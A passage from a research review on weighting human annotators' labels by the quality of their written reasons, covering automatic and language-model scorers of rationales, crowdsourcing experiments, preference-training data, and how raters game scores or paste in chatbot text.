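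Marcoci and colleagues also trained software on 121 features of the texts. It predicted accuracy better than word count did for new rationales on familiar problems, but on new problems it barely matched word count, if at all. Software trained directly on accuracy transferred worst, probably because it had learned words specific to particular problems, such as words about money. The formula that Karvetski and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's scores did transfer to new forecasting questions, so general patterns of reasoning may transfer better than vocabulary. Even so, a developer who fits a scorer to gold labels about medicine should test it before using it on hate speech.

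### Rationales that restate the label

A rater can write "This answer is unsafe because following it could put someone in danger" about any answer. The sentence fully supports the label "unsafe" but adds no information to it. Many automatic scoring methods still rate such rationales highly, because they measure how much a rationale helps a model predict the label, and a rationale that reveals the label helps the most.

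Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to measure only the new information. Their method has three steps:

1. A small model learns to guess the label from the rationale alone. Because it is too simple to follow the reasoning, the words it relies on are probably those that give the label away.
2. Another model rewrites those words to fit each possible label, and leaves the rest of the rationale mostly unchanged.
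3. A larger model learns to predict the correct label from the item and the rationale, using all these versions. Its training penalises it for relying on anything that varies between them.

The score compares this model with one that sees only the item. For an item $x$, rationale $r$ and label $y$, it is the average of

$$\log p(y \mid x, r) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

If a model assigns equal probability to "yes" and "no", and the rationale raises the probability of the right answer to 1, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The table gives results for a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse.

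| Rationale | Without the safeguards | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Relevant facts, then the answer | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| The question turned into a statement | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| The answer alone | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Without the safeguards, a rationale that only states the answer gets almost the maximum score. The safeguards reduce that score to close to zero, and with them, adding the answer to the facts doesn't change the score. RORA's scores for single rationales correlated at 0.36 with people's judgments of how much new information each one gave, compared with 0.05 for an earlier method.

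This would be useful for finding filler, such as the stock phrases that fill the forecasting tournament's records. It is less suitable for setting weights. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RORA doesn't check whether a rationale is factual, so D's claim about decongestants would count as new information. It can also undervalue good rationales on easy items. When a chatbot breaks a rule by asking for a password, a model can already predict the label from the item, so a rationale can add little.

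### Language models as scorers

Language models remove most of the cost of scoring, and the better ones agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested two of Google's Gemma models. On the arguments that Wachsmuth and colleagues' three experts had scored, the larger model's rank correlation with each expert was between 0.45 and 0.47, while the experts' correlations with one another were between 0.43 and 0.55.

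They also tested both models on 15,000 pairs from Gretz and colleagues' dataset. When the larger model gave a clear answer, it chose the argument with the higher crowd score 80% of the time. This rose to 95% when the crowd's scores were far apart and fell to 57% when they were close. A tool like this could find the worst rationales but would help little in ranking ordinary ones. GPT-4o performed similarly on forecasts.

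Other results are weaker. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, compared 12 freely available models with crowd workers' choices between arguments, and the best model reached a kappa of 0.49. Only one worker had judged each pair, so some of the disagreement must come from the workers. In law, even experts agree too little to give a scorer a clear standard to match. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026), two legal annotators agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs when judging which of two arguments was more likely to persuade a judge.

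Ocampo and colleagues ran each model three times and got different answers on fewer than 8% of pairs. But swapping the order of the two arguments changed the larger Gemma model's choice on about 10% of pairs and the smaller one's on about 30%. A developer should therefore present every pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the model's choice changes.

A model can score arguments consistently and still be biased. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that strong models give debate speeches lower scores than human judges do, which wouldn't affect the ranking if every score were lowered equally. But favoring particular kinds of writing changes the ranking. In the legal study, the model judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, while neither human annotator rated them lowest.

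Length is the best-known bias, and developers can partly correct for it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues subtracted points from arguments that were long compared with others on the same question. But some of the bias comes from the human scores used to train software. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained software on the three experts' scores and warned that a length bias in that collection made their results less valid.

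Style affects smaller models more. The small Gemma model's overall choices most closely matched its judgments of rhetoric, while the larger model's most closely matched its judgments of logic. Using the cheapest model to score thousands of rationales could therefore reward raters for writing fluently, even about things they don't understand.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested whether rewarding good arguments leads to good judgments. They had the small model argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels, compare its own arguments in pairs, and learn from the winners. Of the features they tracked, words such as "must" and "should" were most strongly linked to reward, and the model came to use them far more, while using "because", "though" and "even if" less. Reordering the options also changed its verdict less often, in 6.6% of ambiguous cases instead of 14.3%. But its accuracy at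 choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it sided about as often as before with whoever was telling the story.

This is a problem for a developer who wants argument scores to track accuracy. Extreme confidence was one of the clearest signs of a poor forecast, and a judge that gives firm conclusions higher scores could penalise C for admitting that the dose is usually right. However, the experiment involved a small model learning from its own judgments, rather than people whose labels already exist. Training amplifies even slight preferences in a judge, so the effect on a single round of scores should be weaker, at least until raters learn what scores well.

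## Reasons attached to labels and preferences

Asking raters for reasons and weighting their labels by those reasons are separate steps, and either could improve labels without the other. If raters work more carefully because they have to explain themselves, the developer benefits even if nobody reads the explanations. Several crowdsourcing experiments, in which researchers paid strangers online to do small labelling tasks, test the first step. A few also test a crude form of the second by discarding some labels or workers based on what the workers wrote. These experiments use real labels with known answers, so they are closer to the proposal than forecasting research is. But none of them tests the proposal directly by weighting preference or safety labels by the quality of raters' reasons.

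### Asking for the evidence behind a label

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version of the task, workers only gave a label. In another, they also had to paste in two or three supporting sentences from the page. For each version, the researchers collected five labels for each of 700 pages and compared them with official labels from a research programme run by the US standards agency NIST.

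In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) report that single workers were right 65% of the time when they gave only a label and 80% of the time when they also had to give a quotation supporting it. A majority vote of five workers was right 84% of the time without quotations and 92% with them. The researchers ignored what the quotations said when they counted these votes, so the benefit came from asking for them.

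The gain for single workers may be exaggerated. If five independent workers were each right 65% of the time, their majority would be right only about 76% of the time, not 84%, so the figures for the plain task don't fit together well. The eight-point gain in the pooled labels is a more cautious estimate.

Quoting took little extra time once workers had practice. Those who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds per page when they had to quote and 27 when they didn't, though they took longer to reach that speed with quoting. Both versions paid five cents a page, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have avoided or abandoned the quoting task because they expected it to be slow. If hasty workers left, part of the gain in label quality came from their absence. A developer would still get better labels, but might have to wait longer for them or pay more.

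Reasons in the workers' own words seem to help too. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, had workers decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. Under the task's counterintuitive rules, a worker should assume, for instance, that a president has lived in the country they lead, but not that people live where they work. On ten hard sentences, workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, while those who also had to justify each answer were right 66% of the time on their first attempt. Giving reasons had made students' jam ratings less like the experts', but these workers could consult written rules, and having to explain an answer may have led them to check the rules again.

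### Filtering by what workers wrote

McDonnell and colleagues expected accurate workers to pick similar quotations, so they also tried discarding labels whose quotations had little in common with anyone else's. For each page, software scored the similarity of every pair of quotations from 0 to 1, then rounded the highest score down to the nearest tenth to set a cutoff. If the highest score was 0.67, the software kept every label whose quotation scored at least 0.6 against another. The remaining labels went to a vote. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) repeated this on a larger set of pages with nearly 25,000 labels.

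Drapeau and colleagues filtered workers instead of labels. They scored each worker's justifications for five test questions with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade a reader needs to understand a text:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

They then looked separately at workers who scored above the median on at least four of the five questions. In effect, this gives those workers a weight of one and the rest zero, based on their written reasons. The score is a very crude measure of quality. On the paracetamol answer, Rater A's rationale scores about 5, Rater B's 6 and Rater C's 8, but B could reach 20 by joining all four sentences with "and".

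The table shows how accurate the labels were with and without each filter.

| Filter | Labels | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching quotations | Majority of five, 700 pages | 92% | 96% |
| Matching quotations | Majority of five, 4,991 pages | 80% | 78% |
| Readability | Workers' first answers | 66% | 63% |
| Readability | Workers' answers after reading an opposing argument | 71% | 78% |

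The quotation filter helped on the smaller set of pages and slightly hurt on the larger one. One likely problem is that a single passage can show that a page is relevant, but no passage can show that the rest of the page is irrelevant. Workers who correctly reject a page may therefore quote different sentences, while those who wrongly accept it quote the same misleading one. The larger set had a higher share of irrelevant pages (55% compared with 46%), which may explain part of the difference.

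The official labels were also doubtful. Kutlu and colleagues examined 200 pages on which the crowd's majority and the NIST assessor disagreed, and sided against the assessor on 97. Mistakes in those labels could easily account for a fall of two points.

The same experiments test whether quotations add anything to signals that are easier to collect, as the fourth premise requires. On the smaller set, adding the quotation filter to Dawid and Skene's agreement-based method raised its accuracy from 92% to 96%. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that the filter may catch mistakes on particular pages, which a single reliability score for each worker can't do. But on the larger set, the filter lowered accuracy from 80% to 75%, so the evidence on this premise is also mixed.

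A filter like this would be risky for safety labels because it selects for common reasons rather than good ones. If the three raters of the paracetamol answer had to quote the conversation, A and B might both pick the sentence that gives the dose. C would pick the user's remark about the cold remedy, which neither A nor B had noticed, and the software would discard C's label.

The readability filter is the closest thing here to the proposal, but it didn't pick out people whose first answers were better. All the workers had already passed a short test with known answers, so this is also weak evidence against the fourth premise. Workers with more complex justifications did better only after reading an argument for the opposite answer.

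Even that result is fragile. Drapeau and colleagues settled on readability after trying other ways to find good workers, including law school admission questions, which didn't work, and the length of justifications, which did. They also applied the filter after collecting the data. More seriously, the right answer to every hard sentence was "yes", so the workers who looked more accurate may have been easier to persuade of a "yes". *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) reports that in pilot tests for a later experiment, the same filter excluded many workers without improving the quality of those who remained.

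### Letting raters read each other's reasons

Reasons can also improve labels if other raters read them before deciding on a label. In a third version of McDonnell and colleagues' task, a second worker saw the first worker's label and quotation and could confirm or change the label. The resulting labels were right 85% of the time, about as often as the majority vote of five workers who labelled separately without quoting. When four reviewers checked the first worker's label and the researchers pooled the results, accuracy reached 96%. The quotation filter reached the same accuracy with the same number of workers.

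In Drapeau and colleagues' experiment, reading an opposing argument raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. But bad arguments can be persuasive too. In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a right answer as corrected a wrong one. Arguments written by the researchers changed people's answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but the new answers were no more likely to be right. In forecasting, Schwartz and colleagues similarly found that the rationales that changed the most minds did little to improve accuracy.

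The complete procedure, including the readability filter, was 84% accurate on 20 hard sentences. For the same money, a majority vote of workers who never saw each other's reasons got 58%, and a method that estimated their reliability from agreement got 64%. Buying more separate answers barely helped, because most workers got many of these sentences wrong. The earlier warning also applies to the 84%, because "yes" was again the right answer for every sentence.

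Chen and colleagues replaced the single argument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. On similar sentences, this improved the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for reading one argument. A worker could talk to several partners in turn, so someone with a minority view could win over one person, who might then persuade others. However, a chat took each worker 225 seconds on average, while reading an argument and reconsidering took 14.

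Chats worked even better on word puzzles with many possible answers. In one practice puzzle, workers had to choose which of "business", "card" and "knot" related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The answer is "card", because "business" relates to "corporation" and "knot" is also a unit of speed. Discussion raised accuracy on the real puzzles from 66.7% to 98.8%. Only 12 people took part, and the researchers had chosen puzzles with one clearly best answer that people can recognise once someone explains it.

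The paracetamol answer is partly like this. C could tell A and B that many cold remedies contain the drug, and either of them could look it up. The pooled label would then change without anyone scoring C's prose or deciding how much extra weight it deserves. But Rater D, who falsely believes that cold remedies contain no painkillers, might persuade them just as easily if nobody checked. The developer also shouldn't count three matching labels after a discussion as three independent votes.

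Discussion suits preference labels less well. Schaekermann et al. (2018) point out that earlier work on rater discussion, including MicroTalk, assumed that each disagreement could be resolved. If two raters like answers of different lengths, a discussion may end with one of them giving in, and the developer would lose information about what people prefer.

### Separating mistakes from legitimate disagreement

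Before using weights to correct labels, a developer needs to know which disagreements involve a mistake. Raters' reasons can help identify them, even when the reasons are no use for setting weights.

In a web search for quotations from Sun Tzu, one worker labelled a page "definitely not relevant" but supported the label by pasting in a quotation from Sun Tzu. The worker had probably clicked the wrong button or misunderstood the scale. In another search, about how to identify a Norway spruce, a worker quoted a description of the tree's height and shoots but labelled the page "probably not relevant". Three others quoted the same passage and called the page relevant. All four had found the same evidence and disagreed only about whether it was enough. Comparing their quotations couldn't show which label was right, and the quotation filter would presumably have kept all four.

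Kutlu and colleagues read the quotations behind 1,000 labels, five for each of the 200 disputed pages. They attributed 37% of the labels to worker mistakes and only 6% to differing but reasonable views of relevance. They also judged that about 27% of the labels they agreed with were right by accident, because the quotation was off-topic, contradicted the label or came from another page. AI reward models give flawed critiques for a similar share of their correct choices. Disputed pages aren't typical, but the figure shows that correct labels often come with poor reasons, so a developer who discarded every label with a poor reason would lose many correct ones.

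Software can easily catch some bad work by searching the page for the quoted text. In the full set of labels, 11.5% came with a quotation that the worker had taken from a different page. This check is an advantage of quotations over free text, although a quotation can't express C's point that a warning is missing.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) developed a more systematic method for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They distinguish variation, in which people choose different labels for valid reasons, from error, in which the reason for a label is invalid.

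Suppose the first statement is "The café closes at five" and the second is "You can't buy a coffee there at six." One person might say the second follows, because a closed café sells nothing. Another might say it doesn't follow, because the café could reopen in the evening. Both reasons are defensible. If a third person chose "contradicts" because they misread "closes" as "opens", their explanation would reveal the mistake.

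Four people labelled 500 pairs of statements and explained each label, producing 1,933 explanations. They then judged whether each label and explanation made sense together. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a later analysis of the data, reports that they did this two months after the first round and without knowing who had written what, so they reviewed their own explanations along with everyone else's. Someone who rejects their own earlier reason has probably found a mistake, so a developer can identify likely mistakes without a gold label.

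In a second round on the paracetamol answer, A might read C's explanation and see that "standard painkiller, standard dose" misses the point. But the method depends on what the judges know. If they all shared D's false belief about cold remedies, they would approve D's explanation too.

The method is also expensive, because the second round needed 7,732 judgments, about 15 for each pair of statements. A developer could buy 15 more labels per item instead, although extra labels alone wouldn't show whether a minority had a valid reason. GPT-4 was the best automatic method that Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried for finding errors, but it did worse than people. Newer models may well do better, which would make the method cheaper.

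*From Ground Truth to Measurement* uses the second round to separate differences between annotators from the difficulty of the items. It also treats the explanations as a record of people's reasoning at the time rather than a later rationalisation. That assumption seems too strong, given the choice blindness experiments. The second round is still useful, because an explanation can support a label even if it isn't why the person chose that label.

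*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) looks for lasting habits in the same data. One of the four people chose "neither" most often, and another was the most likely to choose "contradicts". Weights assigned to each rater can reflect such habits rather than skill. If the items have more than one defensible label, giving one of these people more weight would only move the pooled labels towards that person's habits.

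*EVADE* (2025) has language models, rather than raters, write and check the explanations. This may be a good way to find wrong labels, but it can't be used to learn about raters from their reasons, because they no longer give any.

### Rationales in preference data

Most research on rationales in preference data also treats them as something other than evidence about raters. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, trained chatbots to explain preferences as well as to follow them. A language model, usually the one they were about to train, saw a prompt, two responses and the preferred choice, and wrote an explanation of why that response was better. The researchers then added the explanation to the training loss:

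$$L = L_{\text{preference}} - \gamma \log \pi(e \mid x,\ y_c \succ y_r)$$

The first term is the usual loss for direct preference optimisation, a method that skips the reward model. In the second, $\pi$ is the probability that the chatbot assigns to the explanation $e$ when told that response $y_c$ is better than $y_r$ for prompt $x$. The number $\gamma$ sets how much explanations count compared with preferences. It is the same for every pair, so it doesn't give any rater's label more influence than another's.

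The explanations made training more efficient. On one dataset, ordinary training needed about 9,000 pairs to produce a chatbot whose answers GPT-4o preferred to the starting model's about 60% of the time. With explanations, 3,000 pairs were enough, and the rate eventually passed 66%. The chatbots trained with explanations also gave answers less than a fifth as long on average and did slightly better on a test of general knowledge.

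The content of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the researchers shuffled them so that each described a different pair, the resulting chatbot won less than 1% of comparisons with one trained on the original explanations. When they instead reversed the meaning of each explanation, the resulting chatbot won 10%. The preference labels were the same throughout, so bad explanations can seriously harm training even when the labels are fine. This is a reason to check the quality of explanations before using them as training text, but it isn't evidence that labels with worse explanations are less accurate.

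These model-written explanations can't contain any information about a rater. If a rater clicks the wrong response, the language model will write a fluent defence of the mistake. HelpSteer3-Preference is more relevant to the proposal because people wrote its justifications, but weighting by them would still work only if raters' reasons differ between right and wrong choices.

Just and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that explanations reduce the amount of data needed, but it applies to a kind of explanation that would be useless for weighting. It assumes that the explanation almost determines the preference, and that the preference almost determines the explanation. Writing $Z$ for the preference, $R$ for the explanation and $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, the second assumption is that $H(R \mid Z)$ is at most some small number $\eta$. A choice between two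 responses has at most one bit of entropy, so

$$H(R) \le H(Z) + H(R \mid Z) \le 1 + \eta$$

An explanation that meets these conditions contains little more than the label, as in "The first response is better because it is the better response." C's rationale wouldn't meet them, because nobody could predict a remark about cold remedies from the word "unsafe". The experiments don't depend on this theorem, but the theorem doesn't support the idea that raters who give detailed reasons are more accurate.

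The 2026 work on human critiques by Wang, Wang and colleagues doesn't compare raters with each other either. A test of the proposal would need several raters' labels and rationales for the same items, plus gold labels hidden from the scorer. Researchers could then check whether weights based on the rationales beat equal weights, weights based on word count, and weights based on a few gold questions. None of these studies of preference data makes that comparison.

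In 2022, Anthropic gave some people more influence in a different way, by selecting raters mainly for the sophistication of their written dialogues. This resembles the readability filter, except that people rather than a formula judged the writing, and the writing didn't give reasons for particular labels. Raters who write interesting dialogues may be valuable simply because they give the chatbot harder and more varied material. The eyewitness research is a reason for caution about assuming that they also choose the better answer more often, because what people wrote about their decision was more informative than their other writing.

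The choice also depends on what the raters are for. Coyne argues that if raters stand in for the designers, developers should look for people likely to reproduce the designers' judgments, and if raters supply facts, developers should look for people with relevant expertise. An eloquent rater may have neither quality, and a short test with gold labels would check for both more directly.

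## How raters respond when their reasons are scored

Raters who learn that good writing brings more pay, more work or more influence have a reason to change how they write. Most of the evidence on reasons and accuracy comes from people without that incentive. A score that tracked accuracy in those people might stop tracking it once raters can gain from scoring well (premise 6).

Suppose Rater B, who called the paracetamol answer safe, learns that raters now earn a bonus for rationales that weigh both sides. B might look for reasons the answer might be unsafe, reread the question, notice the cold remedy and change the label, as the developer hopes. B might instead keep the label and add a balanced-sounding remark that requires no checking, or have a chatbot write a balanced defence of "safe".

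A developer has to check the labels as well as the text to tell these responses apart. If rationale scores rise after the bonus starts but accuracy on gold labels doesn't, raters have changed their writing but not their judgment. The test is harder to interpret when raters use chatbots. If B lets the chatbot pick the label too, accuracy may well rise, since a good current model would probably account for the cold remedy. But the developer would be paying a person for a judgment it could have got directly from the model, and raters who use the same chatbot will repeat its mistakes.

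Some scores are very easy to raise. If Rater A wrote "Standard painkiller. On the other hand, standard dose", AutoIC would raise the score from 1 to 3 for the stock phrase alone, while a trained person would still give the text a 1. A single phrase is less likely to raise a language model's score, but raters could still learn which wording the model scores highly. The small model that learned from its own judgments of arguments came to use "must" and "should" far more often.

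### A tournament that scored reasoning

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes the most relevant experiment, which ran in the last year of the Good Judgment Project. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to three kinds of scoring for ten months. One group was scored only on accuracy (outcome accountability), one only on reasoning (process accountability), and a hybrid group on both equally. All the forecasters first took the same 90-minute course, which taught guidelines such as using comparison classes and reviewing past mistakes.

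Half of the reasoning score came from behaviour that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and including links in rationales. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful each comment was and how well it applied the guidelines. About 11 people rated each comment, without seeing the writer's probability.

| What the group answered for | Brier score of the pooled forecasts | How often a comment led a reader to change their forecast |
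|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |

These Brier scores run from 0 to 2 because they add the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for "yes" and "no". The group held accountable for its reasoning wrote the most persuasive comments but made the least accurate pooled forecasts. When readers changed their forecasts, the forecasts improved by about the same amount whichever group wrote the comment.

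The trained forecasters also rated comments from the reasoning group as more useful than those from the accuracy group. That difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for comment length and the number of guidelines writers reported using. If a developer pooled everyone's forecasts and weighted them by these ratings, the reasoning group would gain influence even though its forecasts were less accurate.

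The same data also offer the proposal some support. Across the whole experiment, people whose comments got higher ratings still tended to forecast more accurately, with a correlation of 0.27, even though about two-thirds of the participants knew that the ratings counted towards their score. So the incentive didn't eliminate the link between ratings and accuracy. But teamwork raised both, which probably explains part of the correlation, and volunteers may have been less tempted to pad their comments than people whose income depends on the score.

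A lack of feedback, rather than gaming, may also explain most of the reasoning group's poor accuracy. The accuracy group received an accuracy score whenever an event settled a question, about three times a month, while the reasoning group got its accuracy scores only after the season ended. The gap between the groups grew over time, as one would expect if the accuracy group was learning from its scores. Raters seldom find out whether their labels were right under any scheme, so scoring their reasons would take less of this feedback away from them.

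Holding people accountable for their reasoning may still be better than not holding them accountable at all. A separate set of forecasters who got no feedback on either reasoning or accuracy had a pooled Brier score of 0.411. However, they were recruited separately and had no training, so this comparison is much weaker than the one between the three groups. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, reports that accountability generally didn't improve judgment on politically charged tasks or tasks dominated by chance, and sometimes made it worse. Developers should be especially careful, then, about assuming that accountability will improve labels on political content.

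People may also dislike having someone grade their reasoning. Among those who worked alone, 78% of the reasoning group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the accuracy group.

### Longer rationales and higher text scores

Karvetski and colleagues measured how the text of the rationales changed, using data from all four years of the tournament they studied. The table gives the change associated with each condition, controlling for the other conditions. Accuracy is in standard deviations of forecasters' scores on a question. The two middle columns of text scores compare rationales of equal length. The last column adds the effect of the extra words, estimated from the same regressions.

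| Condition | Extra words | Accuracy | Comparison classes | Dialectical complexity | Dialectical complexity, with extra words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process accountability | 21 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Training | 16 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Teamwork | 9 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Superforecaster status | 26 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Process accountability lengthened rationales more than training did, but improved accuracy less than half as much. Even that 0.04 improvement may be an overestimate. In the year of the experiment, trained people who worked alone had an average accuracy of 0.01 without process accountability and 0.00 with it, although those with it wrote 16 more words per rationale. In teams, accuracy was 0.21 without it and 0.18 with it, and rationales were 20 words longer with it.

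The comparison-class score rose by the same 0.02 in every condition, while accuracy gains ranged from 0.04 to 0.23. A developer who saw only that score couldn't tell whether people had become much better forecasters or had merely learned that comparison classes were on the list of guidelines.

Dialectical complexity looks more trustworthy when texts of equal length are compared, since it then rose least under process accountability and most among superforecasters. Without that adjustment, process accountability raised complexity about as much as training or teamwork did, so a developer who uses such a score should at least correct it for length.

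The result also doesn't show that complexity is hard to fake, because the project didn't score forecasters on complexity and they had little reason to fake it. It scored them on its guidelines, the first of which concerned comparison classes. If a bonus had depended on using words like "however", forecasters would presumably have used them more often.

### Machine-written rationales

Raters who have to explain every label can save effort by having a chatbot write their rationales, even without a bonus. A bonus for good prose makes this more tempting.

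Estimates of how often participants use chatbots to write their answers vary widely. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded what people typed, copied and pasted during a five-minute survey about drones. They suspected participants of using AI if they copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. They suspected 8% of the 50 people recruited through Prolific, a site popular with academic researchers, and 84% of the 49 recruited through Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm who had used a chatbot.

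The answers suspected of coming from chatbots would do well under many scoring rules. On one open question, they had a median of 31 words and covered four themes, while other people's answers had 12 words and one theme. Yet only 67% of the suspected chatbot users passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others. Chatbots pass that check easily, so these users may have pasted chatbot text into the open-answer boxes and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

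If a developer weighted people by how many reasons they gave, and 8% gave four reasons while everyone else gave one, that 8% would hold 26% of the total weight. The comprehension results suggest that they would also be less attentive than the rest. However, 41 of the 46 suspected chatbot users came from Mechanical Turk and nearly all the others from Prolific, so the comparison may reflect differences between the two sites as much as the effect of chatbot use.

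In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of participants from a popular research platform reported using language models to help them answer open-ended questions. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers had noticed machine-written answers. Nine of the 155 people who completed that survey admitted to using AI on it.

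A study that looked for surveys completed entirely by a chatbot, rather than by a person pasting in some of its text, found lower figures. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the work and built the detection tool, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the results because the company hasn't released the tool. The researchers suspect that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts instead of chatbots, because the responses were poor, while chatbots that the researchers ran through the survey beat people on nearly every measure.

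These rates may not apply to a developer's own raters. People who work for one contractor for months probably have more to lose by cheating than strangers on Mechanical Turk, but they also have to fill in far more text boxes.

Detection of machine-written answers is unreliable. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed such answers, 28 treated unusually fast work as a sign. But in the drone survey, suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for other people (a difference that could be chance). Someone who copies a question into a chatbot, waits and pastes back the answer may not save any time. Judging by style is also risky, because a rater who writes formal English without using a chatbot could lose pay or work.

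Preventing people from pasting text leads some of them to give useless answers instead. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave such answers, for example "yes" to an open question, and the researchers estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used a language model. A polite request may work better with honest people. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom the researchers asked to avoid AI showed signs of using it, but that could also be luck, since only four participants were suspected of using it in the ordinary version.

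Machine-written rationales distort the weights most when only a minority of raters use them, because those raters' feedback then counts for more just because they used a chatbot. If every rater used the same chatbot, their rationales would score about the same and the weights would be nearly equal, so the developer would waste money on scoring but do little harm.

### Why the best weight falls as gaming gets easier

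Economists have studied the same problem in search rankings and credit scores. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model people who know that a decision depends on a score and who can raise that score at some cost. Applied to rationales, each rater's score is

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

Here $\eta$ is the score the rater would get with no incentive, and $\beta$ is the weight the developer puts on the score. $\gamma$ is the rater's gaming ability, and $m$ describes how easily anyone can manipulate the score. Raters inflate the score more as $\beta$ increases.

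Suppose rater C would naturally score 1 and never games the score, while rater B would naturally score 0 but gains 1.5 points by gaming for each unit of weight the developer puts on the score. At a weight of 1, B scores 1.5 and ranks above C. At a weight of 0.5, B scores only 0.75 and C stays ahead. The developer therefore ranks the two correctly only by putting less weight on the score.

The developer wants to estimate $\eta$ from $x$. Assume that gaming ability is unrelated to the natural score, and that the developer corrects for the average amount of gaming. The expected squared error, as a share of the variance in natural scores, is then

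$$(1-\beta)^2 + k^2\beta^4$$

The first part is the cost of using too little of the real differences between raters. The second is the noise that gaming adds. The number $k$ measures how much raters would differ in gaming at full weight, compared with how much they differ naturally. It rises as manipulation gets cheaper. The error is smallest when

$$2k^2\beta^3 + \beta - 1 = 0$$

The table gives the solution for several values of $k$. The developer would get an error of 1 by ignoring the score and treating everyone as average.

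| Ease of gaming ($k$) | Best weight | Error at the best weight | Error at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 16 |

If a developer measures the score before raters know about it and then gives it full weight, the result at $k = 1$ is no better than ignoring the score, and at $k = 2$ it is much worse. Rationale scores deserve only a small weight even without gaming, so the weights in the table are best read as fractions of that small weight.

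A more careful developer might keep collecting new data and adjusting the weight until it matched raters' current behavior. At $k = 1$ this process would settle at 0.68, still above the best weight of 0.59. A weight slightly below 0.68 loses hardly any information but noticeably reduces gaming. The developer has to commit to the lower weight, though, because once raters game less, the data will always seem to justify a higher one.

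Gaming does harm in this model only because some raters do more of it than others. If everyone inflated their scores by the same amount, the developer could subtract it. The harm is also smaller if accurate raters are better at gaming, because inflation then tends to favour the raters whose feedback should count for more. And if raters put the extra effort into rereading the question instead of polishing their prose, the developer may want to give the scores more weight to encourage it.

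Frankel and Kartik suggest that when there are several features, a decision-maker should reduce the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. For rationales, that probably means reducing it most on word count and stock phrases, and least on checkable facts about the conversation. The model fits chatbots less well, because pasting in a chatbot's text replaces the rater's natural score, while padding a rationale only adds to it. No correction can recover a score that has been replaced.

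### Countermeasures and their costs

The simplest protection is to keep pay and job security independent of the score. Raters who earn a fixed amount per label have little reason to care how much each label counts, unless they want to influence the result, as some people who label political content might. But fixed pay doesn't reward raters for thinking harder or discourage them from using a chatbot to save effort.

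Raters who don't know the scoring formula will find it harder to pad their reasons in ways that raise their score. Chang and colleagues told forecasters roughly how they calculated the behavioural half of the reasoning score but not which behaviours counted. They had no group that knew the full formula, so the experiment can't show whether secrecy helped. They also point out that people in laboratory studies of accountability usually don't know what their audience wants. That may be why accountability sometimes improves judgment in these studies, since people who can't tailor their answers to the audience may try to anticipate whatever a critic could ask.

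If the scoring formula is secret, paid raters can't challenge a score they don't understand, or learn from it. They may also work out the formula by talking to each other, especially if the developer sends them examples of good rationales, as the tournament did. Changing the features regularly would make the formula harder to learn, but the developer would have to test each new feature against gold labels. Several features that predicted accuracy in one forecasting study failed to do so in the next.

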